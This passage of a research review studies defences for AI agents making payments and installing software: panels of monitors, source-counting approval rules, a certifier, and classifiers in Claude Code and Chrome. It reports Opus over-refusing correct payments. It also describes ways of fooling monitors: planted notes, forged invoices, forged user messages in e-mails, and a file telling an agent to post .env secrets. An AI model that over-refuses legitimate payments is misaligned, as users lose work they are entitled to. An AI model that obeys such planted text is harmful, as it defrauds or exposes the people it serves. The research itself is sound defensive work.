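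### Two directions of failure

In both studies, the largest groups of monitors that an attack fooled into approving a fraud were the four that read the invoice, the four that read the vendor record and the four that read the portal. No attack reliably fooled monitors that read two different sources into approving the same fraud.

The design guaranteed part of this result, since only the readers of a source can see what an attacker has put in it. It did not guarantee that a forged source would mislead all four models or that notes in the justification would fail to get frauds approved, but both happened. In the pilot, those notes produced one approval in 4,320 verdicts. The attacker had almost nothing to learn from there, because nearly every version it tried scored zero. In the confirmation, the attacker could see how close most of the monitors came to approving, but even its best notes got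 their target to approve only 8.3% of the practice frauds.

Notes planted in a source worked better. One that claimed the supplier's account had changed led the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that read that source to approve between a third and a half of the frauds, while Ministral approved 1%. An attacker therefore does not always have to forge the account number, but the notes still misled only the models that read the altered source.

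Blocking a correct payment was much easier. All 54 of the pilot's blocking attacks fooled some monitors, and the largest groups fooled together contained 8 to 10 of the twelve monitors, spread over all three sources. Notes written for one model often worked on others. In the confirmation, all 38 notes that targeted one or two of the models made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments. Of these notes, 17 did the same to Qwen, 9 to Llama and none to Gemma.

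A likely reason for the difference is that a monitor must overlook a mismatch between two account numbers to approve a fraudulent payment, but can block a correct one just by accepting one more reason for caution.

The blocking notes depended on the justification. When Zanolini hid it from copies of the twelve monitors, no attack fooled any of them on as many as half of the payments, and no note made any model block more than 6.7%. Hiding the justification only removes the text that carried the attack, so it does not make the models more robust. But it is a simple remedy where the request and the records contain everything a monitor needs, as they did here.

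### Counting sources instead of votes

If a forged source can fool only the monitors that read it, requiring the monitors that approve a payment to have read at least two sources between them will stop the fraud.

Suppose a thief forges an invoice and the agent proposes to pay it. The four monitors that read the invoice find that the account numbers match, so they approve. The other eight see the supplier's real account number and reject. The two-source rule blocks the payment because all the approvals come from one source. A majority vote also blocks it, since only four of the required seven monitors approve, but this is only because each source has the same number of readers. If seven of the twelve monitors had read the invoice, a majority vote would have approved the payment, while the two-source rule would still have blocked it.

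In Zanolini's balanced panel, counting sources is better than counting votes because it lets more correct payments through. A vote count has to require at least five approvals, because a forged source can produce four. But the most effective blocking notes left only two to four monitors approving. One such note made all the Llama, Qwen and Ministral monitors reject correct payments, so only the three Gemma monitors, which each read a different source, still approved them. Three approvals are too few for any safe vote count, but they come from three sources, so the two-source rule approves the payment.

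Zanolini compared the rules on attacks that had not been used to choose the rules' settings. The strongest competitor was a vote that gave more weight to monitors that had been more accurate on earlier attacks.

| Rule for approving a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
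| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (at least 7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All twelve approve | 0% | 99.3% |

The two-source rule beat the weighted vote by 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 9.8. Zanolini had predicted at least 5. The advantage remained when the attacks were divided in four other ways. When Zanolini instead held back all the notes written for one model, the two-source rule still did better each time, but three of the four differences were below 5 points.

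Nearly all the test payments were under attack, so a company would see different percentages in daily use. A company that faces few blocking attacks would gain less by switching from a weighted vote to the two-source rule, though the rule also needs no earlier attacks to set weights.

The remaining 0.1% of frauds got through because a monitor outside the corrupted source approved by mistake. Requiring two approvals from outside any single source would prevent this, but it raised the share of blocked correct payments to 13.2%. Zanolini had predicted an increase of at most 2 percentage points.

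### The condition for a safe and usable rule

An approval rule is safe if it never lets a fraud through, and usable if it never blocks a correct payment. (Zanolini calls the second property "live".) Whether any rule can be both depends on which groups the attacks can fool. Let *M* be the set of all monitors, *A* any group that an attack can fool into approving a fraud, and *R* any group that an attack can fool into rejecting a correct payment. A safe and usable rule exists if and only if

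A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and every R

If one attack can make some of the monitors reject a correct payment, and another can make all the rest approve a fraudulent one, no rule for combining their verdicts can handle both attacks correctly, even if the attacks never happen together. Suppose a panel has two language models, one reading the invoice and one the portal, and a fixed program that compares the payment with the vendor record. One day a planted note persuades both models to reject a correct payment, and only the program approves it. Another day a thief alters the vendor record, and only the program approves the fraudulent payment. The verdicts are the same on both days, so any rule based on them must make the same decision both times, and will either pay the thief or block the correct payment.

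The pilot's criterion was stricter than this condition. The two groups that together contained all twelve monitors had both blocked correct payments, and neither could be fooled into approving a fraud. No pairing of a group that approved frauds with a group that blocked correct payments covered the whole panel, so the pilot's data did not rule out a safe and usable rule.

A weighted vote has to meet a harder condition. Give the monitors weights that add up to 1 and approve when the approvers' weight reaches a threshold *t*. To be safe, every group *A* must weigh less than *t*. To be usable, the monitors outside any group *R* must weigh at least *t*. Together these require

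max w(A) + max w(R) < 1

where *w* is the total weight of a group. Now suppose that an attacker can forge any one source, or persuade any three of the four models to reject. Whatever the weights, the readers of some source weigh at least 1/3, and some three models weigh at least 3/4. The sum is at least 13/12, so no weighted vote can work. The two-source rule can, because the fourth model still has a monitor on each of the three sources.

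### The prediction that failed

Zanolini had predicted that the twelve monitors in the confirmation would satisfy the condition, but they did not. A single blocking note that the attacker had optimized against Gemma fooled all but two of them, the Qwen and Gemma monitors that read the invoice. A forged invoice can make those two approve a fraud, so no rule for this panel is both safe and usable against every attack in the study. Under the plan fixed in advance, Zanolini had to report a negative result and drop the paper's intended headline claim.

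Seven of the ten fooled monitors rejected between 50% and 65% of the payments, so they only just counted as fooled, and some of them would still have approved many of the payments. In a separate test, an attacker could choose the most damaging of the study's 84 attacks for each rule. The attacker chose this note against the weighted vote, blocking 60% of correct payments, and a different attack against the two-source rule, blocking 10%.

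Zanolini had also planned a version with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, which is a fixed program that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record. A false vendor record can mislead it, but a note cannot. Given the note that defeated the other ten monitors, the rule engine would approve along with the two invoice readers. The approvals would come from two sources, so the payment would go through. With the engine included, the panel satisfied the condition, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

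Twelve models easily outvote one rule engine in an ordinary vote, but under the two-source rule, the rule engine and a single model reading a different source are enough to approve a payment.

The engine is not enough if an attacker both corrupts the vendor record and persuades all the models to reject the same correct payment, because no monitor is left to approve it. To withstand *b* forged records as well as notes that persuade every model, a company needs 2*b* + 1 monitors that cannot be persuaded, each with its own independent record. For one forged record, that is three rule engines. The rule has to require approvals from *b* + 1 sources because the attacker can fake *b* of them, and *b* + 1 uncorrupted sources have to remain so that a correct payment can still be approved.

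Zanolini concedes that three such engines would make the language models unnecessary for this task. But an invoice is usually an e-mail and a portal is a web page, so a person or a program must first find the account number in them. A rule engine also cannot judge a contract clause, or notice that a payment matching every record is a duplicate, unless somebody has written a rule for it.

### Frontier models

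Zanolini also replayed, on larger models, a sample of 340 items from the pilot's attacks. Each model read each of the three sources in turn. Zanolini did not pre-register this part.

More capable models did no better against forged records. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 cases, and each was wrong exactly when its own source contained a forgery. Gemini 4 Argon differed from them in one case, where a planted note made it block a correct payment. Raising the reasoning setting for Opus, Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed none of 900 verdicts.

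The models differed much more in how they responded to notes in the justification. No note there got a fraud past any model in this sample, but several models blocked correct payments.

| Model | Correct payments blocked because of notes in the justification |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8% |
| Opus 5.5, Astra, Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% |

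Size does not explain these figures. Gemma is the smallest model in the table, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than any of the four small ones. The comparison favours DeepSeek, because the attacker had optimized its notes against the small models. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek no longer followed the notes in the justification, but it approved all 15 frauds that came with a planted account-change notice in the source it read, up from 4 without reasoning. The numbers are small, but they suggest that more reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to some kinds of text even when it helps against others.

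Zanolini then had other models rewrite notes specifically against Opus. With DeepSeek as the writer, none of 640 verdicts on new payments was wrong. With a small Llama model as the writer, no fraud got through, but Opus blocked 11 correct payments. All 11 had the same text in the invoice e-mail, which was the Llama model's refusal to write an attack. The software had inserted the refusal into the invoice.

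In a follow-up, Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained this apparent trace of tampering. It refused 7% when the invoice mentioned a security filter and none when the extra line was neutral. Each time it refused, Opus reported that all the payment details matched, then treated the odd line as evidence of tampering. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Opus was the only one of the four to use extra reasoning on these payments, so its refusals could be due to the model's caution, the extra reasoning, or both.

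The study counts these refusals as errors because the payments were correct. A company might reasonably want a person to look at such an invoice, but requiring every monitor to approve would also let anyone who can add a suspicious line to an e-mail hold up payments. Zanolini gives an example in which a rule engine checks the vendor record and two models check the invoice and the portal, one each. If both outside sources look tampered with and each model independently refuses 30% of the time, the two-source rule approves 91% of correct payments, compared with 49% for a rule that needs all three approvals.

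For a panel of only Opus and Astra, counting sources had no advantage over a majority vote, which also made no errors because each source had the same number of readers and no note persuaded any of them. For a panel of three DeepSeek copies, the best rule that kept frauds out still blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because the same notes persuaded all three. The two-source rule is most useful for a mixed panel, where notes can persuade some monitors but not others.

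### Stronger attacks and other tasks

The results depend heavily on notes failing to get frauds approved. Zanolini points to experiments by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which optimized persuasion led monitors of coding agents to let harmful actions through. If notes in the justification could do the same for payments, one note could fool readers of several sources, and the two-source rule would allow the fraudulent payment.

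The attackers here were fairly weak. A small model wrote the notes for the main studies, the search against Opus cost about $76, and nobody optimized notes against Astra or Argon. An attacker that tried to change the two-source rule's decision, rather than a single monitor's verdict, failed, but it was the same small model and could rewrite only one text field. When Zanolini replayed an old note from the pilot on new payments, it fooled all the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral monitors, which added a vulnerable group that the confirmation's own attacks had not found.

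These findings come from one synthetic task, in which Zanolini made the three sources independent. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) examines whether real records offer three independent sources. The findings are most likely to carry over to similar checks, such as those on refunds, access rights or changes of bank details. They are less relevant to judgement calls, such as whether an e-mail is appropriate, where two competent monitors could disagree without either having been fooled.

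### Shared source or shared model

Designers often try to make monitors independent by using models from different companies. To test whether this helps under attack, Zanolini measured how strongly errors coincided within each of the 66 pairs of small monitors. The table shows how well several facts about a pair predicted this overlap, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

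| What the two monitors share | Pilot | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The same source | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| The same source or the same model | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| The same model | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Errors on the same unattacked payments | 0.14 | −0.11 |

Sharing a source predicted joint failure well, but sharing a model hardly did. Zanolini had expected the model to matter more for blocked payments, but there too the source mattered more (0.70, against 0.17 for the model). The values depend on the mix of attacks. Many attacks corrupted a source, which by design affects only the monitors that read it, so a study with fewer such attacks would probably find a weaker link between sharing a source and failing together. The last row is weak evidence because the monitors made few errors on unattacked payments.

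Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models make many of the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. They compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. But accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

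This also affects models that judge other models' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

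κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for how accurate those models were.

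More recent work largely agrees. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.39. By the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for *n* judges, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although each was right more than 90% of the time. Model family does matter on some tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product data, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

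Because these studies gave the models sound questions, they measured the errors models still make when the evidence is good, not the common-cause errors that Zanolini's forged records produced.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested both changes in one experiment, using faulty data instead of an attacker. Each unsafe action could go ahead only if two model calls approved it.

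| The second call uses | The same source | An independent source |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 74.2% approved | 33.3% approved |
| A different model | 62.9% approved | 22.9% approved |

Changing the source cut unsafe approvals by about 41 percentage points and changing the model cut them by about 11, and the two effects were roughly additive. The benefit of a separate source depended on that source being sound. With two different models and a stale shared feed, an independent source cut unsafe approvals from 81.7% to 7.3%, but the rate was still 41.4% when every source had degraded.

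*FinVeriQA* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to financial questions. When the evidence contained wrong figures, a check that read the same evidence flagged only 35% of the answers. It flagged 68% of the answers written by a reasoning model, and a check with independent evidence flagged 90% of those.

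## How many independent sources exist: payments, sanctions lists and software packages

A separate source helped in these experiments, but the experimenters supplied it, and real records may not have one. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Anmol Pandey and colleagues count how many independent sources support real sanctions entries and software packages, and work out what a check can safely do with each number of sources. Most of the facts they examined had only one or two independent sources.

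### The fewest parties behind a fact

Pandey and colleagues count the parties that an attacker would have to corrupt. Each statement of a fact depends on one or more parties, and corrupting any one of them is enough to remove the statement. For example, an entry on Britain's sanctions list depends only on Britain if Britain made the decision itself, but on both Britain and the United Nations if Britain copied the entry from a UN list.

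Write D(s) for the set of parties that a statement *s* depends on. The count is

m = min { |X| : X contains at least one member of D(s) for every s }

where *X* is a set of parties and |X| is the number of parties in it. So *m* is the smallest number of parties that an attacker must corrupt to remove every statement of the fact. He and Yu's κ comes from the same calculation if a panel has to be unanimous, with reviewers in place of statements.

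| Entries that a check finds | What each entry depends on | *m* |
|---|---|---|
| UN list only | UN | 1 |
| UN list and a British copy | UN; Britain or UN | 1 |
| British and Swiss copies | Britain or UN; Switzerland or UN | 1 |
| UN list and a separate British decision | UN; Britain | 2 |

A copy can't raise *m*, because an attacker who corrupts the UN to remove the original entry removes the copy as well.

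In May 2026, one UN decision led to changes in several other sanctions lists in this way. On 21 May, a Security Council committee removed seven people, all reportedly dead, from its list of those linked to ISIL and Al-Qaida, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). Britain removed the same seven the next day, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) gives the UN as the source of all seven designations. Switzerland also changed its list on 22 May, because it applies UN changes automatically, as the Swiss government's *Sanctions* (2026) explains. The EU followed with a regulation dated 2 June, which *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2026), from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, also links to the UN decision.

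An agent that looked up one of these people in all four lists in early May would have found four entries, all resulting from a single decision. In the last week of May, it would probably have found that the EU list differed from the others, only because the EU had not yet updated it.

A sanctions list can be a copy of a copy. In November 2025, the Security Council decided to remove Syria's transitional president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, from its sanctions list, as the United Nations (2025) reported. Britain then removed him too. The Guernsey Financial Services Commission's *Sanctions Notice* (2025) passed on the British change, because Guernsey gives effect to Britain's sanctions regulations. An entry in Guernsey can therefore depend on Guernsey, Britain and the UN, but *m* is still 1.

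A British bank is legally bound by every entry on the British sanctions list, including those copied from the UN list, but it can't use the copied entries to check whether the UN made a mistake.

### How the certifier decides

Pandey and colleagues built a certifier, a program that either allows an agent's action or abstains and passes the case to a person.

1. Before reading any untrusted document, it uses the user's request to fix the transaction, the sources that count and a limit on the amount. Otherwise an attacker could steer the agent towards a different transaction whose records all agree.
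2. A language model reads each source in a separate call, so that an instruction planted in one document cannot affect how the model reads another.
3. The program puts the values into a standard form, so that a difference in spacing or number format does not look like a disagreement.
4. It gives each controlling party one vote on each field that it puts to a vote, however many documents that party has issued.
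5. It pays only if the payee, the amount and the account all pass.

The fourth step matters because a thief who controls a supplier's mailbox can send an invoice, a reminder and a statement of account, all with the same false number. A program that counts documents would give the thief three votes. Discarding copies would not help, because all three documents are originals. In one test with two sources, a corrupted party issued two original records, and a certifier that gave each original a vote accepted the false value. A version of the certifier that gave each party one vote abstained.

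The program also has to know who issued each record, or an attacker could invent new parties and cast a vote as each of them. When the researchers removed this authentication in a simulation, attacks using invented parties succeeded every time. Attacks also succeeded every time when the researchers removed the key that ties each record to one transaction, because an attacker could then use an amount from a different order.

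The certifier only checks that the invoiced amount is within what the buyer authorized, plus a tolerance. The amount is not put to a vote. This limits the loss, but a supplier who inflates an invoice and stays below the limit will still be paid the inflated amount.

### One forged source among three, and among five

The certifier can count votes in two ways. The agreement rule accepts a value only if every source gives it. The threshold rule assumes that at most *k* of the *N* sources are corrupt, and accepts a value if at least *N* − *k* sources give it and no other value has that many votes.

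The table assumes that the sources are independent and that all the forged ones give the same false value.

| Sources | Forged | Agreement rule | Threshold rule with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Abstains | Accepts the true value |
| 3 | 2 | Abstains | Accepts the false value |
| 5 | 1 | Abstains | Accepts the true value |
| 5 | 2 | Abstains | Abstains |
| 5 | 4 | Abstains | Accepts the false value |

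With *k* = 1, a value needs two votes from three sources or four votes from five, and in both cases the sound sources provide them. The second row shows what can happen if a company assumes that one source is corrupt when two are. That mistake does less harm with five sources, because a second forgery only makes the certifier abstain.

In general, at least N − k sources are sound, so the true value always gets enough votes. A false value can get at most *k*. To make sure that it falls short, *k* has to be smaller than N − k, which means

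N > 2k

Abstaining safely takes fewer sources than finding the right value. The agreement rule accepts a false value only if every source is corrupt, so k + 1 sources are enough when at most k are corrupt. If one source is corrupt, a company needs two sources to avoid a wrong payment and three to make the right one. If two are corrupt, it needs three and five respectively, and if three are corrupt, four and seven. The redesigned 737 MAX has two sensors, so it can only abstain if one of them is wrong.

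These figures apply only if each corruption affects one source. If one party controls three of five documents, corrupting that party changes three values, and a majority vote cannot correct them.

Under the agreement rule, as with a unanimous panel of monitors, anyone who can alter one source can stop the payment.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

A better rule for weighing the evidence could not get around these limits. Suppose an invoice lists account A, the vendor record lists account B, and at most one of them is forged. Either A is correct and somebody has altered the vendor record, or B is correct and the invoice is forged. The check receives the same two documents in both cases, so whichever account it chooses will be wrong in one of them.

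Pandey and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call an action feasible if it fits the user's request and at most *k* corrupt parties could account for every source that disagrees with it. A check that must never take a wrong action may act only if exactly one action is feasible, since that action is then right in every scenario that fits the evidence. If two are feasible, the evidence can't show which is right, so the check must abstain.

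A check that acts whenever exactly one action is feasible therefore abstains no more often than any other safe check. To reduce abstentions, a company has to find more evidence or assume a weaker attacker.

Checking the fields together can sometimes settle a case that checking each one separately cannot. Suppose an invoice and a contract name different payees. The invoice also asks for $9,000, while the purchase order and the goods receipt both give $6,000. If four separate parties issued these documents and at most one is corrupt, it must be the invoice's issuer, because otherwise the purchase order and the receipt would both be false. The contract must then name the right payee. The certifier that Pandey and colleagues built decides each field separately, so it would find one document supporting each payee and abstain, which is safe but stricter than the theorem requires.

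The hidden attack on power grids works for the same reason, since a real state of the grid could produce the false readings.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) applies a similar argument to claims in ordinary text. In one example, an e-mail asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the claim is true and refuse it if not. Suppose the agent cannot check the claim and acts on the e-mail with probability *p*. It then carries out an attack with probability *p* and blocks a genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, even if the agent decides at random.

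The proof assumes that there are two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things, including the results of any verification. It also assumes that the action is appropriate in the first situation but not in the second, and that an attacker can create the second using only the inputs they control. The standard for an appropriate action is taken as given.

The theorem does not show that every deployment contains such a pair, or that further verification cannot remove the ambiguity. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that a trusted verifier who correctly tells the agent whether the action is appropriate would remove it. They also argue that these cases will become more common as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can keep inventing new contexts and each method of verification covers only some of them. This may well be right, but it is an informal argument that the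 theorem does not establish.

They also ran an experiment in which one model repeatedly rewrote e-mails to make an assistant send a reply that its user had not authorized. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, this worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original e-mails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread, where the assistant could not verify who had written it. The experiment is strong evidence that agents without another source are easy to mislead. It is weaker evidence that they can't be given one, because in many cases a search of the user's sent mail would probably have exposed the forgery.

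Pandey and colleagues count abstention as safe, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count blocking a legitimate action as an error. A company has to care about both measures, since a payment system that always abstains is safe but makes no legitimate payments.

### Why a single source needs a trusted anchor

If a field has only one source and that source might be corrupt, a check can't establish whether the value is genuine by examining that source alone. For example, the account number on an invoice could be the supplier's or a thief's. A safe check therefore has to abstain unless it also has a trusted anchor, which is a record the attacker can't alter.

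Pandey and colleagues treat the account number as a field of this kind. Their certifier accepts an account only if it is on a list the company approved when it took on the supplier and the bank confirms that the holder's name matches the payee. The bank's confirmation is not enough alone, because a thief may have an account in a matching name. When the researchers removed the approved list in a simulation, that attack succeeded every time.

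The theorem gives no protection if the thief can also get an account added to the approved list, for example by persuading a clerk to update the supplier's details.

### How often sanctions lists corroborate one another

Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 sanctioned people, companies and other entities to find out how often real records offer several sources. The data came from OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions*, which combines lists from around the world. The researchers first counted every dataset as a separate source, then counted datasets from the same jurisdiction or body as one.

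| Sources for an entity's designation | Every dataset counted separately | Datasets from the same issuer merged |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

On the stricter count, about 15% of entities have at least three sources, enough to outvote one corrupt source. About 25% have at least two, enough to detect a disagreement. The other 75% have only one issuer, so a check has to rely on that issuer or use an anchor.

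Even the stricter count is an upper bound, because it does not account for copying between jurisdictions. The seven people the UN removed in May would presumably have counted as having at least four sources, although all four listings came from one decision. OpenSanctions notes that nearly all sanctions lists build on the UN's.

Copies of the UN list cannot account for much of the 15%, though. That list has only about 1,400 entries, roughly 2% of the number of entities in the study, so discounting its copies would lower the figure by two percentage points at most. Other copying and coordinated decisions may matter more. France's asset-freeze list has 8,075 entries, Monaco's has 8,086, and the EU's main financial sanctions file has 8,299. The similar sizes suggest a lot of overlap but do not prove that one list copied another.

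A sanctions check can work with less corroboration than a payment needs. If it stops a transaction whenever any list names the recipient, an attacker who wants to hide a sanctioned company has to remove it from every list. The check therefore still catches the company when up to m − 1 of the m lists are corrupted. But one false entry is enough to block a legitimate payment.

Nobody has published a similar count for ordinary invoices, and the sanctions figures can't be used in its place. A company may well have a purchase order, a contract and a bank confirmation for the same supplier, but it would still have to find out who can change each one.

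### Software packages and the missing third witness

Pandey and colleagues made a second count using npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. An agent may want to confirm which source-code repository a package came from before installing it. The package's registry entry names a repository. The package may also have build provenance, a signed record of the repository and build system that produced it. The repository may name the package in return.

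None of the 450 packages had all three forms of evidence from independent sources, though 16% seemed to. GitHub's build service had produced every provenance record, and the repositories were on GitHub too, so an attacker who took over one repository could forge both pieces of evidence. Counting these as one source left about 90% of the well-attested packages with exactly two. None of the 300 Python packages had three independent sources either, though 32% seemed to.

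They also considered a repository's reputation as a possible third source, since an attacker can't easily fake years of activity and many contributors. Across 307 repositories, the median age was 11 years. They did not count reputation, however, because a long history shows that a repository is well established but not that a particular package came from it.

Two sources are enough for a check to abstain safely. In a simulated attack that changed the registry entry to point to a malicious repository, a rule requiring the sources to agree accepted none of the 450 false entries, while a check that relied on the registry accepted all of them.

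*Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the project that defines security levels for building software, describes a real attack through GitHub in May 2026. Attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a maker of JavaScript tools. They submitted a proposed code change, and a badly configured automatic process ran it with the trusted repository's privileges. Their code planted altered files in a cache. When TanStack's release process later used that cache, the planted code took a login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages on npm.

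The packages had valid provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. A check that compared the registry, the provenance and the repository would probably have found that all three agreed, because the packages had come from TanStack's own pipeline. The evidence showed where the packages came from, but not whether TanStack had intended to publish that code.

The attack also suggests that when a GitHub pipeline releases packages, two sources may count as only one against some attacks. The registry accepted the packages because of a token issued to the pipeline, so the attackers did not have to break into the registry separately.

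A more independent source would be a rebuilder, an outside party that builds the package again from the same source code on its own computers. The altered cache would not have affected the rebuilder, so comparing the two builds could have exposed the difference. This works only if the package builds identically each time and the source code itself is not malicious. SLSA also notes a simpler warning sign, which is that both release runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. Stronger isolation between builds would have blocked this route.

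### A live test with five independent documents

Pandey and colleagues also tested the certifier with five language models. Each model handled 80 payments, each with five documents. For 54 of the payments, the researchers had planted an instruction in one document to change the payee, the account or the amount. For comparison, each model also read all five documents together and proposed a payment without any check.

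| Model | Followed the planted instruction when reading that document alone | Made the fraudulent payment after reading everything together | Certifier made the fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Four sound documents did little to protect models that read all five documents together. GPT-5.5 sometimes rejected the false value when the other documents contradicted it, but both Gemini models and Haiku almost always followed the planted instruction. The certifier used the same models as readers and still paid correctly, because the four sound documents outvoted the fifth. It seldom blocked correct payments. Without an attack, it abstained on one of 26 payments when using Opus and on none when using the other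 models.

In a separate run with three documents and the agreement rule, the certifier made no fraudulent payments either, but when a document was corrupt, it could only abstain. It also abstained on up to 12% of the payments when there was no attack, because small differences in how a model read the documents prevented unanimous agreement.

The researchers compared the certifier with simplified versions of other defences. One followed the logic of CaMeL and FIDES, which restrict what untrusted data can do, and made no payments because every important value came from an untrusted document. Another used a list of approved vendors and refused every legitimate new payee. The certifier paid all of these new payees, but it needs several documents for each payment to do so. If the account number has only one source, the certifier also needs an approved list, and a new account has to wait until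 somebody adds it.

The live test used attacks from fixed families, and nobody optimized them against the models or the certifier. An adaptive attacker never caused a wrong payment in 2,000 simulated cases, but those cases involved no language model. Zero failures in 54 attacks per model is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The theorem gives a better reason for confidence, but only if its assumptions hold.

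### One model reading every source

One of those assumptions is that the model reads sound documents correctly. In normal use, the same model reads all of them, so it is a shared input. If it consistently misread a certain kind of account number, it could make the same error on five independent documents, and the certifier would accept the result. A malicious model provider could cause the same failure on purpose. Reading each document separately does not prevent either problem.

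To see how likely such errors were, Pandey and colleagues ran another 150 payments with each of five models, and with a panel that used a different model for each document. Each of these six arrangements involved 654 readings of sound documents. Two sound documents never produced the same wrong value in any arrangement, and the certifier made no unsafe payments.

The test did reveal a smaller reading problem. Some models occasionally converted the Cyrillic letters in one vendor's name to Latin ones, and the certifier treated the two spellings as different names. Opus converted the letters most often but did so consistently within a payment, so its readings still matched. Haiku converted them inconsistently, which caused the certifier to abstain on 4% of payments.

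Using several models could reduce the risk of a shared misreading, but this test can't show whether it does, because the single models made no dangerous errors either.

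## Checks that never read the untrusted text: Claude Code and Chrome

In the certifier that Pandey and colleagues built, a language model still reads every document, though it reads each one separately. Two widely used products keep untrusted documents from the check entirely. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier judges the agent's actions without reading the files, web pages and other tool outputs the agent has read. In Google's Chrome browser, the User Alignment Critic checks the browsing agent's actions without receiving the raw web pages. An instruction planted in a file or page can still mislead the agent, but it can't reach the check directly. The check also can't use anything in that file or page as evidence.

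### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate was 97% by August 2026.

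Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did object when they had something more substantial to read. Some had stopped using approval prompts entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

Anthropic also ran a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the study software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, although they knew they were being evaluated.

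In the published counts, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so 110 would have got past both checks. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they give no reason to expect a tired reviewer to make up for the classifier's mistakes, even when the dangerous command is in plain view.

### A planted instruction in Claude Code

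Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. File reads and ordinary edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows or forbids them.

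Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to post .env to a web address for validation. A .env file typically holds passwords and access keys. Suppose the user has only asked the agent to get a project running.

| Step | What the agent has read | What the classifier has read |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request | The request |
| The agent opens the file | The request and the planted instruction, perhaps with a warning attached | The request |
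| The agent tries to post .env to the address | All of the above, and its own reasoning | The request and the command |

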